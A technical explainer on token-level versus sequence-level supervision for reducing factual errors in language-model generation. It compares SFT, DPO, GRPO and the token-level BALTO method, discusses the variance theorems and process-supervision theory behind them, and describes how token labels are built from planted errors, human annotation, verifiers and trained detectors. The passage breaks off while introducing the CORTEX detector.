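# Token-level versus sequence-level supervision for reducing factual errors in language-model generation

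## What are token-level and sequence-level supervision?

Token-level and sequence-level supervision are two ways of training a language model to make fewer factual errors. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In token-level supervision, each token of a training text has its own label or reward for correctness. In sequence-level supervision, the whole text gets one label, score or preference. Factual errors are often small, such as a wrong month or figure in an otherwise accurate paragraph, so the two approaches can provide very different information about the same mistake during training.

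At each step the model takes an input $x$, such as a question or a document to summarise, together with the tokens written so far, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A sampling procedure picks one, and the step repeats. The probability of a complete output $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ is the product of these conditional probabilities:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)\times \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1)\times \cdots \times \pi_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_{<T})$$

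Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$. A training method can therefore change the probability of an output only by changing the probabilities of its tokens, even when it uses a single label for the whole output. Deciding which tokens' probabilities to change, and by how much, is the problem of credit assignment. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys work on this problem and describes generation as a chain of decisions in which every token is one action and the reward arrives only after the last.

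### Two kinds of factual error

A model that summarises a document can contradict it or add something it does not contain. Comparing the summary with the document is enough to catch these errors. A model that answers from what it learned in training can make false claims about the world, and catching those requires outside evidence, such as an encyclopaedia or retrieved web pages.

The terminology for these errors is unsettled. The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) covers tasks that have a source text. It calls an output intrinsically hallucinated if it contradicts the source, for example if a summary says the first Ebola vaccine was approved in 2021 when the source says 2019. An extrinsic hallucination is neither supported nor contradicted by the source, and the survey notes that these additions are sometimes true and even useful. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues,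 2025) uses the same two terms but defines them differently. Its intrinsic hallucinations are inconsistent with the input, which includes unsupported additions, and its extrinsic hallucinations are inconsistent with the model's training data.

They also distinguish both from factuality, or correctness about the world. Suppose a document says the 2024 Olympics took place on Mars, and a model is asked where the games were held according to that document. If it answers "Paris", it is right about the world but has still hallucinated. A model whose training data ended in September 2023 might name Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics. That answer is wrong about the world, but by their definition it is not a hallucination, because it matches what the model learned. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) counts errors of world fact as hallucinations and divides the field into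 factuality and faithfulness. Broadly defined, hallucination is content that the source document or reliable evidence does not support, which covers both kinds of error. Faithfulness is narrower and means agreement with a supplied source.

### One summary and its labels

Suppose a newspaper reports that a town council approved a new bridge in November and that work starts in spring. A model summarises the article: "The council approved the bridge in October. Work starts in spring." Everything is right except the month. (Huang, Carvalho and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift*, illustrate token labels with the same swap of "October" for "November"; the bridge is an invention.) Counting each word and each full stop as one token, the summary has thirteen tokens. With 1 for correct and 0 for wrong, its possible labels look like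 this:

| Unit | Labels for the October summary |
|---|---|
| Token | "October" 0; the other twelve tokens 1 |
| Span | "in October" 0 |
| Claim | "The council approved the bridge" 1; "The approval came in October" 0; "Work starts in spring" 1 |
| Sentence | First sentence 0; second sentence 1 |
| Whole output | 0 |
| Preference pair | The same summary with "November" is better than the one with "October" |

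Spans and claims lie between single tokens and whole sequences. A span is a run of neighbouring tokens. A claim is a unit of meaning, which Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *BALTO*, define as a minimal stretch of text that makes a factual assertion and that a checker can verify on its own against the reference document. Claims are convenient to check but hard to convert into token labels. The claim about October needs the council and the bridge to make sense, and neither of those is wrong, so a researcher who wants token labels must decide whether to mark every word of the claim as wrong or only the month. Li and colleagues mark only the error wherever they can isolate it. For example, if a response puts a fall in revenue at 11.4% and the figure is false, they mark only the figure.

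The numbers used as token labels vary between papers. Huang and colleagues use 1 for a sound token and 0 for a corrupted one. Li and colleagues use +1 for a token in a supported claim, −1 for an erroneous token and 0 for a neutral one. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) gives every token a score between 0 and 1, with higher values meaning a more likely hallucination, so a zero can mean corrupted, neutral or probably not hallucinated, depending on the paper. Token-level labeling is older than these papers, as *Detecting Hallucinated Content in Conditional Neural Sequence Generation* (2020) framed detection as predicting a binary label at each position of an output, given its source.

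Unlike the other rows, a preference pair is relative. It ranks one output above another but does not show whether the better one is free of errors.

### The standard training methods

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) takes reference outputs, for instance summaries written by people, and raises the probability of each of their tokens given the tokens before it. For one reference output the objective to maximise is

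$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{SFT}} = \frac{1}{|y|} \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

and training averages it over the dataset. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes this as a per-token update, in contrast to preference training, which works on whole responses and can also show the model what to avoid. SFT has no such negative signal. If the October summary slipped into the reference set, SFT would push up "October" with the same weight as "council".

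Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, minimise the following loss, where $y^+$ is the preferred output, $y^-$ the other one, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a frozen reference model (normally the model as it stood before this stage), $\sigma$ the logistic function and $\beta$ a constant that controls how far the model may move from the reference:

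$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

Each update raises the probability of $y^+$ and lowers that of $y^-$, and the update is stronger when the model currently ranks the pair incorrectly. The label is one preference between two whole outputs, but the data can partly localise the error, as in the bridge pair. Both summaries begin "The council approved the bridge in", so the terms for those six tokens are identical and cancel. The first terms that differ are those for "November" and "October". The terms for the words after the month do not cancel exactly, because those words follow different text. Two independently sampled summaries would usually diverge much earlier, so almost nothing would cancel.

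Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems. For each prompt the current model writes a group of $G$ outputs, and a reward function gives each output $y_i$ a score $r_i$. Training then compares each score with the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

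The result is the advantage, the number that says how strongly to raise or lower the probability of what the model wrote. Take four summaries of the bridge article, three of them correct with reward 1 and the October one with reward 0. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the correct summaries each get an advantage of about +0.58 and the October summary gets −1.73. In the standard version all thirteen of its tokens carry that −1.73, "spring" included. If all four summaries had the same reward, the comparison would give no signal at all. The full objective to maximise is

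$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{GRPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\min\Big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)A_i\Big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\right]$$

where $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability of token $t$ under the model being updated, divided by its probability under the slightly older copy that produced the sample. The clipping removes the incentive to push that ratio far from 1 in a single round, and the last term penalises drift from the reference model. Token-level variants keep most of this and replace $A_i$ with a separate $A_{i,t}$ for each token.

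Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) determines which weights training may change, and any of these methods can use it. The original weight matrix $W$ stays fixed, and training adjusts two thin matrices beside it, so that a hidden state $h$ (the vector of numbers that represents a token inside the network) becomes

$$h' = Wh + \alpha BAh$$

with $\alpha$ a scaling constant. $A$ compresses $h$ to $r$ numbers, and $B$ turns those numbers back into a full-sized adjustment. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank of $r = 4$ means training 32,768 numbers in place of about 16.8 million.

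On-policy training uses text that the current model has just generated, while off-policy training uses text fixed in advance. GRPO is on-policy, while SFT and DPO are usually off-policy. This distinction is separate from granularity, since people can put token labels on either kind of text, but it can affect results considerably. *DeepSeekMath* compares the two approaches on mathematics with a 1.3-billion-parameter model, fine-tuning one run on correct answers sampled once from the starting model and another on correct answers sampled from the model as it changed. The two runs performed similarly early in training, but the on-policy run was clearly ahead later. An experiment that compares token-level labels on fixed text with sequence-level rewards on fresh samples therefore changes both the granularity of supervision and the source of the text.

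### Four meanings of granularity

"Token-level" can describe the label, the loss, the credit or the evaluation, and a method may be token-level in one of these respects and sequence-level in the others. The table shows the first three for the methods above.

| Method | Correctness label | Loss | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | None | Sum over tokens | Equal for every reference token |
| DPO | One preference per pair | Compares two whole outputs | One weight per pair, upward for the preferred output and downward for the other |
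| GRPO with one reward per output | One score per output | Usually a sum over tokens | One advantage per output |
| GRPO with token advantages | Usually one per token or claim | Sum over tokens | Varies from token to token |

SFT is the easiest to mistake for fine-grained supervision because its loss has a term for every token, but none of those terms indicates whether the token is correct. GRPO causes similar confusion. *VeriGate* (2026) explains that implementations apply the probability ratio and clipping token by token but use the same advantage for the whole output. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) writes the objective with a single ratio for the complete output and keeps the same advantage formula, which changes the granularity of the loss but not of the credit.

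The cleanest way to see credit is a formula that *DeepSeekMath* uses to compare training methods. Leaving aside the average over the training data, the update has the form

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{J} = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} c_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

and the coefficient $c_t$ is the credit of token $t$. In SFT it is always 1. In GRPO with one reward per output it is essentially $A_i$ at every position, apart from the effects of the ratio, the clipping and the drift penalty. Credit is token-level in a useful sense only when $c_t$ depends on what is right or wrong about that particular token. There are intermediate cases too. In one variant *DeepSeekMath* scores every step of a mathematical solution and sets a token's advantage to the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later ones. Uniform credit is not hopeless, either: Zhang calls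 it crude but finds that it works for shorter outputs.

Sequence-level supervision is often mislabeled when its reward is computed from individual claims. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) includes among its baselines a reward that splits a response into claims, checks each one and returns the share that pass. The October summary, with two correct claims out of three, would score 0.67, while a strict verdict on the whole output would give 0. The claim-based score is more informative, but if training then turns it into one advantage for all thirteen tokens, the supervision is still sequence-level because the advantage doesn't indicate which claim failed.

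Token labels can also contain only sequence-level information. *KCTS* (2023) describes an earlier way of training classifiers that copies one label for the whole sequence onto every token, and warns that this ties harmless tokens to the hallucination label. *Token-Level Credit Assignment Optimization for Generative Document Retrieval* (2026) cites many methods that instead infer a separate reward for each token from preferences between whole responses. These methods use sequence-level labels to assign token-level credit, and the quality of that credit depends on the inference.

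The unit used for evaluation can differ from the unit used for training. Chen and colleagues' own method trains on one verdict per output, but they grade long answers by the proportion of claims that are wrong. Huang and colleagues train on token labels and grade summaries by having a verifier, a model that judges support, score each sentence, then averaging the results. A perfect verifier would give the October summary 0.5 on that scale and 0 if it judged the summary as a single unit. When Huang and colleagues scored 300 summaries both ways, the sentence-based scores tended to be slightly higher, and the rank correlation between the two was 0.79. Absolute scores from studies with different units are therefore not comparable, and although the two scales mostly agree on which summaries are better, they could rank summaries of similar quality differently.

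## What does each kind of label tell the model?

Hallucinated tokens are rare, but responses that contain a few of them are common. In a pilot study, Li and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on FinLLM-Eval, a financial benchmark whose answers must rest on supplied figures. Hallucinated tokens made up 2.77% of a response on average, with a median of 1.87%. Yet when the model answered each question eight times, at least one of the eight responses contained a hallucination for 94.7% of the questions.

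The failures also clustered, with groups of five or more hallucinated responses accounting for 76.6% of all hallucinations. In the main experiments, the untrained model was fully faithful in 34.6% of its answers on this benchmark. If failures at that rate were independent, only about one group in 5,000 would have none, but in the pilot about one in nineteen had none. So the model usually answers some questions faithfully and fails on others almost every time. This matters because GRPO with a strict verdict learns only from groups with mixed results.

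### One response under two kinds of credit

If two of the eight responses sampled for a prompt are faithful (reward 1) and six are not (reward 0), GRPO gives every token of a faithful response an advantage of about +1.73 and every token of a hallucinated one about −0.58. Suppose one of the six hallucinated responses has 100 tokens, of which 3 are wrong, 60 belong to supported claims and 37 are neutral, meaning they assert nothing checkable.

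Li and colleagues propose balanced token-level policy optimization (BALTO), which gives each wrong token −1 and divides an equal positive total among the faithful tokens. In this example, there are 3 wrong tokens and 60 faithful ones, so each faithful token gets 3/60, or +0.05. Neutral tokens get 0.

| Tokens | Number | GRPO, each | GRPO, total | BALTO, each | BALTO, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
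| Wrong | 3 | −0.58 | −1.7 | −1 | −3 |
| Faithful | 60 | −0.58 | −34.6 | +0.05 | +3 |
| Neutral | 37 | −0.58 | −21.4 | 0 | 0 |

Under GRPO, 97% of the penalty falls on tokens that are not wrong. GRPO also penalizes the wrong tokens less than BALTO does, and normalization widens the gap because GRPO divides by all 100 tokens and BALTO by only the 63 factual ones. A response with 30 wrong tokens would have received the same −0.58 as this one with 3.

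Token-level labels provide much more information than sequence-level labels. If a quarter of responses are faithful, labeling one response as faithful or unfaithful provides about 0.8 bits. If a 100-token response is already known to contain three wrong tokens, identifying them provides about 17 bits.

### What averaging recovers

The table makes sequence-level training look worse than it is, because it shows a single response. Training averages over many, and on average the misplaced penalties tend to cancel. Write $g_t = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ for the direction that makes token $t$ more likely, $r$ for the reward and $p$ for its mean. Then

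$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[r] = \mathbb{E}\Big[(r-p)\sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t\Big]$$

The right-hand side uses one number for the whole output and exactly equals the gradient of the expected reward. This is because, for any given prefix, $g_t$ averages to zero over the tokens the model might write next, so a penalty the model would receive whichever token it chose contributes nothing in expectation.

For example, if all eight responses in the group open with "Revenue", that word gets +1.73 twice and −0.58 six times, which sums to zero (ignoring differences in length). Later tokens rarely share a prefix, so their penalties cancel only over many samples.

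Averaging leaves each token with an expected credit, which is the chance of a faithful response once the token is there minus the chance just before it. Suppose a response must next state a figure, the model gets the figure right half the time, and a response with the right figure ends up faithful 60% of the time. The chance of a faithful response is 0.3 before the figure. The right figure raises it to 0.6 and a wrong one lowers it to 0, so their expected credits are +0.3 and −0.3. A word that doesn't change the chance has an expected credit of zero.

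Sequence-level supervision can identify the wrong token, but only with many samples. If any error makes the reward 0, tokens after the first error can't change the reward, so their expected credit is zero, even if they contain a second error. The model can learn about that second error only from responses where it appears with no earlier error. A reward equal to the share of correct claims avoids this problem because each further error lowers it.

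### How much variance token labels remove

The cost of relying on averages is variance, and Li and colleagues prove a theorem that compares the two methods on it. They hold the rewards and token labels fixed and ask how much the summed gradient still fluctuates. Their assumptions are that all token gradients share one covariance matrix up to a correlation factor, and that the average correlation between two tokens is not negative. With $T$ the length of the response, $N^-$ the number of wrong tokens and $\sigma_g^2$ the variance of a single token's gradient, they obtain

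$$V_{\text{GRPO}} \ge T\sigma_g^2, \qquad V_{\text{BALTO}} \le 4\,\mathbb{E}[(N^-)^2]\,\sigma_g^2$$

The first bound holds because GRPO gives weight to all $T$ tokens and its squared advantage averages 1. The second holds because the absolute values of BALTO's weights sum to at most $2N^-$, and in the worst case all the tokens' contributions point in the same direction. BALTO is therefore guaranteed to have lower variance whenever $4\,\mathbb{E}[(N^-)^2] < T$. If each of the six failures in the example has 100 tokens, 3 of them wrong, the left side is 27, well below 100.

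The condition fails for long responses because its left side grows with the square of the number of errors. At a fixed error rate of 2.77%, it holds up to about 326 tokens. At the median rate of 1.87%, the limit is about 715 tokens. If the number of errors varies between responses, the limit is lower, because the average of the squares exceeds the square of the average. Sparse hallucinations are therefore not enough to guarantee the result, as Li and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix.

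But the condition is only sufficient, so BALTO may well have lower variance than GRPO even when the condition fails. Suppose token gradients are uncorrelated. For a 1,000-token response with 28 wrong and 600 faithful tokens, BALTO's squared weights sum to about 29, while GRPO's sum to 1,000 on average. Real token gradients presumably fall somewhere between this case and the worst case, but the theorem doesn't show where.

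There are other reasons not to rely heavily on the theorem. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it covers only fluctuation within a fixed pattern of rewards and labels, not variation between patterns, and that it ignores clipping and length normalization. In the 100-token example, normalization alone shrinks the guaranteed margin from 27 against 100 to roughly 68 against 100. Lower variance also doesn't necessarily mean a better signal. Multiplying every advantage by 0.1 would cut the variance a hundredfold without making the direction of the update any more accurate. In training on RAGTruth, a collection of retrieval-based tasks, Li and colleagues measured a mean gradient norm of 0.020 for BALTO, against 0.145 to 0.214 for the response-level methods. That fits the theorem, but smaller weights could also produce it.

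### When faithful responses are very rare or very common

Their second theorem concerns the two ends of training. With a strict verdict, and $G=\sum_t g_t$ for the whole response, GRPO's expected update is

$$\mathbb{E}[A\,G] = \sqrt{p(1-p)}\,\Big(\mathbb{E}[G \mid r=1] - \mathbb{E}[G \mid r=0]\Big)$$

When almost no response is faithful, $p$ is close to 0 and the update shrinks toward zero. The penalty for an unfaithful response is $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$, which grows in size without limit as $p$ approaches 1. BALTO's expected update instead scales with $1-p$, so it is largest when most responses are unfaithful and shrinks as the model improves.

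The first half points to a real problem, but Li and colleagues attribute it to GRPO's normalization, which seems wrong. Dividing by the standard deviation raises the signal. Without that step, the factor would be $p(1-p)$, about a tenth as large at $p=0.01$. The problem comes from having so few successes to compare with. At a 5% success rate, and assuming independent samples, about two thirds of groups of eight contain no faithful response, so a strict verdict provides no training signal for them. Token labels still mark the errors in these groups, and a claim-based score can still rank the failures. This is an argument against strict verdicts more than against sequence-level credit in general.

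The second half is weaker, because the penalty diverges only in an idealised calculation with the true success rate. GRPO computes the rate from the group, and in a group of eight the lowest possible advantage is $-\sqrt{7}$, or about −2.65, which occurs when there is a single failure. Large penalties are also rare, and the expected update goes to zero at this end of training as well. A milder problem remains, which is that the average squared advantage stays at 1 while the expected signal shrinks, so updates become noisier relative to the signal late in training.

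BALTO's weights can also exceed the theorem's bounds. They stay between −1 and 1 only if wrong tokens don't outnumber faithful ones. In a response with ten wrong tokens and two faithful ones, each faithful token would get a weight of +5.

### Two different objectives

The two methods estimate different gradients, so comparing their variance is less conclusive than it would be if they estimated the same one. The sequence-level update with a strict verdict is designed to raise, on average, the probability of a fully faithful response. BALTO's update favours tokens according to a rule, and the two theorems don't show that this rule raises that probability as fast as possible.

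In the example, GRPO assigns +1.73 to every token of the two faithful responses, while BALTO gives those tokens no training signal. Li and colleagues designed BALTO this way so that the model has no incentive to pad its answers with safe claims. As a result, the model never learns directly from a response that got everything right.

The more important difference concerns earlier choices. Suppose a report gives this year's revenue but not last year's, and the model writes "Revenue was 90 million, up from". It is now very likely to invent a number. BALTO penalises whichever number appears and gives the words "up from" no blame. The expected sequence-level credit does reach "up from", because writing those words is what lowered the chance of a faithful response. A token label that serves directly as an advantage covers the error itself and ignores the decision that led to it. (The penalty may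 still spread to the lead-in indirectly, through the weights that all tokens share.)

A researcher can combine the two by treating token labels as rewards and including later tokens' rewards in each token's advantage. Li and colleagues sketch this extension for PPO (proximal policy optimization), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that trains a second model to predict future reward. They have not tested it, and they note that the resulting advantages may no longer sum to zero.

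### What the theory of process supervision adds

Reinforcement-learning theorists have studied a closely related question, mostly for mathematical reasoning. They call feedback on each step process supervision and feedback on the final result outcome supervision. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that, under certain conditions, learning from outcomes needs at most polynomially more data than learning from steps.

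Their construction is simple. Collect outputs that each have one total reward, and fit a model of per-step rewards whose sum matches those totals. Then use the fitted rewards as if they were real step labels. For a policy $\pi$ and $n$ outputs collected under another policy, the error in estimating how good $\pi$ is grows at most like

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $H$ is the number of steps, $|\mathcal{R}|$ the number of candidate reward models and $\delta$ the allowed chance of failure. $C$ measures coverage: it is the largest ratio between how often $\pi$ visits a situation and takes an action there, and how often the data do.

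This works because many different paths pass through the same situation. An overestimate at one step can hide an underestimate at another in a single output, but if the first half were badly misjudged, combining different first halves with the same second half would produce totals that don't match the data.

Scores for factual accuracy can meet the condition that the total reward be a sum of step rewards. The share of correct claims is roughly such a sum. A strict verdict, which fails a text for any error, looks more like a product, but it can be rewritten as 1 minus a penalty at the first error, so additivity is not the real obstacle.

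Coverage is the obstacle to applying the theorem to language models. When each token is a step, the situation includes all the text so far, so two different prefixes never lead to the same situation. The argument about shared situations then doesn't apply, and $C$ becomes a ratio between the probabilities of entire outputs, as Jia and colleagues concede in their discussion of DPO for language models. If a new policy makes each token of some 300-token answer just 5% more likely, the whole answer becomes about two million times more likely. So the theorem doesn't settle whether one verdict per output is nearly as good as token labels for a language model. A neural network treats differently worded prefixes with the same content in similar ways, which may restore some of the sharing.

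Two later papers find cases where outcome feedback is exponentially worse. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) extend the positive result to a learner that gathers its own data, again with bounded coverage. They also construct two-step problems where the data needed grows exponentially with the number of reward parameters when learning from outcomes, but only quadratically when learning from step rewards. Short outputs therefore don't guarantee that outcome feedback is efficient, although the construction is artificial and it is unclear whether factuality rewards resemble it.

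Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, argues that the equivalence result does not extend to long reasoning chains because their coverage ratio grows exponentially with length. In the paper's model, each later step weakens the signal that an early error leaves in the outcome. For one choice of initial signal strength, if each step preserves 90% of the signal, a million outcomes are enough to judge steps up to about 110 steps from the end. If each step preserves 70%, the limit is 32 steps.

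A summary with a false date remains wrong, so the error doesn't blur in this way. Under a strict verdict, though, other errors can mask it. If each claim is independently right 95% of the time, correcting one claim raises the chance of a faithful verdict from 0 to about 38% in a response of 20 claims, but only to about 5% in a response of 60. This gain again decays exponentially, but with the number of other claims rather than with position. The effect on a claim-based score falls much more slowly, from 1/20 to 1/60.

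Emadi also warns against adding up step scores when every step has to be right. A process with 100 steps, each with 99% accuracy, has an expected score of 99 out of 100 but only a 37% chance of being entirely correct. This is an argument against fine-grained rewards if the goal is a response with no errors. The sum may be closer to what people want for a long report in which one wrong detail is tolerable.

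One standard argument for process supervision is that in mathematics a faulty derivation can reach the right answer. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) notes that step labels often reveal errors that final answers hide. This argument does not apply to a strict factuality verdict, which covers the whole text and so reflects every wrong token if the verifier is accurate. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that outcome training works better when the correctness of the steps largely determines the outcome, because it then favours reasoning that carries information about the steps. In factuality, the correctness of the tokens fully determines the verdict, but the model still has to learn which token made a text "unfaithful".

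Jia and colleagues also prove that the advantage function of any policy is a valid process reward, given a way to complete a partial output many times and check the results. The advantage is the expected credit described above, the change in the chance of success that a token brings about. Rewarding a token by the chance of success after it, without subtracting the chance before it, can lead to a worse policy. Correctness labels differ from advantages. A predictable word in a true claim is correct but doesn't change the chance of success, so its advantage is zero, whereas BALTO may give it a positive weight.

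### What a token label expresses badly

Credit assigned to individual tokens is only as reliable as the information it is based on. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S2T-RLHF*, argue that dividing a noisy score for a whole response among its tokens can amplify the noise, and that many tokens can't be judged alone because they have no meaning outside their sentence. They propose dividing the score among sentences first. Their point about meaning applies both to token credit inferred from a sequence score and to labels from a checker that compared each claim with a document, but their warning about noise applies much less to the checker's labels.

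Omissions are the clearest example of an error that token-level labels can miss. If the council approved the bridge on condition that the state pays half, the summary "The council approved the bridge" is misleading, yet none of its tokens is false. A checker that extracts and verifies claims will pass every one, so BALTO gives the response no signal. Li and colleagues' experiments account for omissions only in the evaluation, by checking whether a response has at least as many claims as one from the untrained model. This check judges the whole response, but it is crude because a trivial claim can replace an essential one. Sequence-level labels do not automatically catch omissions either, and a strict faithfulness label would accept an empty answer. But a person or model comparing two complete summaries can prefer the one that mentions the condition.

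Errors in a relation have no obvious location. Suppose the source reports that the council overruled the mayor, and the model writes "The mayor overruled the council." Both nouns and the verb match the source, but the roles are reversed. One could mark the two nouns or only the verb, but either choice has a drawback. A label of −1 on "mayor" penalises a sound beginning, because the sentence could have continued "was overruled by the council". When the evaluator cannot isolate the error, BALTO marks the entire claim, which recreates on a smaller scale the problem that token labels were meant to solve. Li and colleagues also list implicit claims and long-range reasoning among the cases where their labels are likely to be noisy.

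Some errors follow from earlier errors. Suppose the council approved the bridge in November and work starts in April, five months later, but the summary reads: "The council approved the bridge in October, six months before work starts." "Six" is false according to the source, so token-level labels penalize it as much as "October". But "six" is consistent with what the model had already written, and "five" would have made the summary contradict itself. Penalizing "six" there discourages correct arithmetic. Under a strict verdict, the expected credit for "six" is zero because the response had already failed, and the blame falls on "October" or on whatever made "October" likely.

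## Where do the labels come from, and how reliable are they?

Token-level labels identify the exact words that are wrong. Researchers get these labels by planting errors in correct text, asking people to mark errors, having a language model check each claim, or training a detector. Labels for whole outputs require less precision, but they often come from the same kind of checking and contain the mistakes it makes.

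### Errors planted in correct text

The easiest way to know where an error is in a text is to insert it deliberately. Huang and colleagues train on FAVA, a dataset of model-written summaries with edits that imitate typical hallucinations. Such edits can insert, delete or replace anything from a single token to a whole sentence. Tokens in a span that an edit introduced get the label 0, and all other tokens in the edited summary get the label 1.

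Labels made by editing summaries take little work to produce, because nobody has to compare the summary with its document, and they show exactly which tokens were changed. But their accuracy depends on the original summaries. If an original summary already contained a false date, that date would be labeled 1, meaning correct. The labels also miss deletions, because removing something, such as the condition on the bridge's approval, leaves no token to mark.

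### Errors marked by people

RAGTruth contains answers that several language models wrote from supplied references, with hallucinated spans marked by human annotators. Furumai, Haruta and colleagues (2026) write in *CORTEX* that they know of no other public benchmark for retrieval-based answers with human-marked spans fine enough for token-level evaluation. They use its question-answering part, which has 5,934 answers.

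Human labels describe errors that models actually made, but they cover only the answers annotators have read, not the new ones a model generates during on-policy training. Li and colleagues therefore use a verifier's labels instead of the human annotations when they train on RAGTruth.

Token labels can also come from coarser annotations. In HalluRAG, another set of retrieval-based answers, GPT-4o labels each sentence as a whole, and Furumai and colleagues mark every token of a hallucinated sentence as hallucinated. This probably raises the share of tokens labelled as errors considerably. A detector that ranks tokens at random has an average precision equal to that share, and the weakest detector in their tests performs close to chance on both datasets. Its scores therefore suggest that about 5% of tokens carry an error label in RAGTruth and about 27% in HalluRAG. The datasets also differ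 in other ways, including whether the references are relevant to the question, so the labelling method may explain only part of this gap.

For translation, Huang and colleagues convert word-level quality annotations from the MLQE-PE dataset into token labels. They do this for English to German, English to Chinese, Romanian to English and Estonian to English. A poorly translated word isn't necessarily unsupported, so a 0 here can mark errors other than hallucination.

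### Claims checked and mapped back to tokens

Li and colleagues label each new response with one call to a verifier, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. They prompt it to extract the statements that contain information, compare each one with the matching passage in the reference, and quote the smallest fragment that is wrong. A statement fails if it conflicts with the reference or doesn't appear in it.

A program then turns the quoted fragments into token labels. It first looks for an exact match in the response. If it finds none, it searches again ignoring Markdown formatting, then ignoring whitespace, and finally ignoring Markdown, whitespace and punctuation differences together. Every token that overlaps the matched characters gets −1. The same text can sometimes be split into tokens in more than one way. If splitting the response again doesn't reproduce the tokens the model generated, the program decodes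 the original tokens step by step to see which characters each one covers.

Tokens in the accurate part of a hallucinated claim are labeled neutral. If overlapping claims would give a token different labels, it gets the error label. Li and colleagues define a claim as a minimal stretch of text, but their prompt asks for "informational sentences", so the positive labels may often cover whole sentences, including words with little factual content.

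### Trained detectors

A trained detector scores every token directly, without writing out an analysis. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* introduces TokenHD, a method for training such detectors. They learn mainly from solutions to mathematical problems, so most of the "hallucinations" are faulty steps and wrong results, not conflicts with a document. The labels come about as follows:

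1. GPT-4o-mini writes two solutions to each problem.
2. Four critic models (o4-mini, GPT-4.1, QwQ-32B and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1) read each solution and quote the fragments they consider wrong.
3. o4-mini repairs the quotations, because critics often reformat or paraphrase what they quote. On average only 64% of the fragments match the solution exactly at first, and 98% do after up to three rounds of repair.
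4. Every token that overlaps a fragment gets a 1 and the others get a 0. Averaging several critiques by the same critic gives each token a score between 0 and 1.
5. A weighted average combines the four critics.

The weights $w_k$ come from a small validation set with reference scores $s_t$ from stronger models. If $\bar a_t^{(k)}$ is critic $k$'s average score for token $t$, the weights minimise

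$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(s_t-\sum_{k=1}^{4}w_k\,\bar a_t^{(k)}\Big)^2\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{k=1}^{4} w_k=1$$

The weights are about 0.60 for o4-mini, 0.30 for GPT-4.1, 0.09 for QwQ-32B and close to zero for the fourth critic. If o4-mini marked a token in every critique, GPT-4.1 marked it in half of them and the others never did, the token would score about 0.75. Labels computed with these weights agree with the stronger models' labels much better than labels from a simple average do. F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged tokens that are wrong) and recall (the share of wrong tokens that are flagged), rises from 60 to 78 out of 100.

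On solutions that contain errors, the 8-billion-parameter TokenHD detector reaches an F1 of 64 to 68 on five benchmarks. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model that scores whole reasoning steps, reaches 8 to 35, so TokenHD leads by 30 to 57 points. For this comparison, the researchers had to copy each step's score to all of its tokens, which severely handicaps the step-level model. If 5 of a step's 40 tokens are wrong, a step-level model that correctly rejects the step flags all 40, for a precision of 12.5% and an F1 of only 22. GPT-5 and o3 also produced the reference labels using the same prompts that the critics received, so TokenHD learned a similar convention about where an error begins and ends. The result shows that step scores make poor token labels, but it is weak evidence of whether step-level models are worse at recognising errors.

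Another experiment in the same paper isolates the effect of granularity better because the token and paragraph hints come from the same detector. GPT-4o-mini tried to correct its own wrong solutions, with up to three attempts each. It fixed 19.9% of them with suspect tokens highlighted, 19.1% with whole paragraphs highlighted, 16.9% with no hint about location, and 20.3% with the reference error spans. Paragraph hints therefore provided most of the benefit over three attempts. Finer localisation mattered more on the first attempt, when the model fixed 11.4% with token hints, 8.9% with paragraph hints and 8.5% with none.

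CORTEX is closer to the problem of faithful answers. Furumai and colleagues run an open model over a finished answer twice, with and without the references, and subtract the internal representations of each token:

$$\Delta h_t = h_t^{\text{with}} - h_t^{\text{without}}$$

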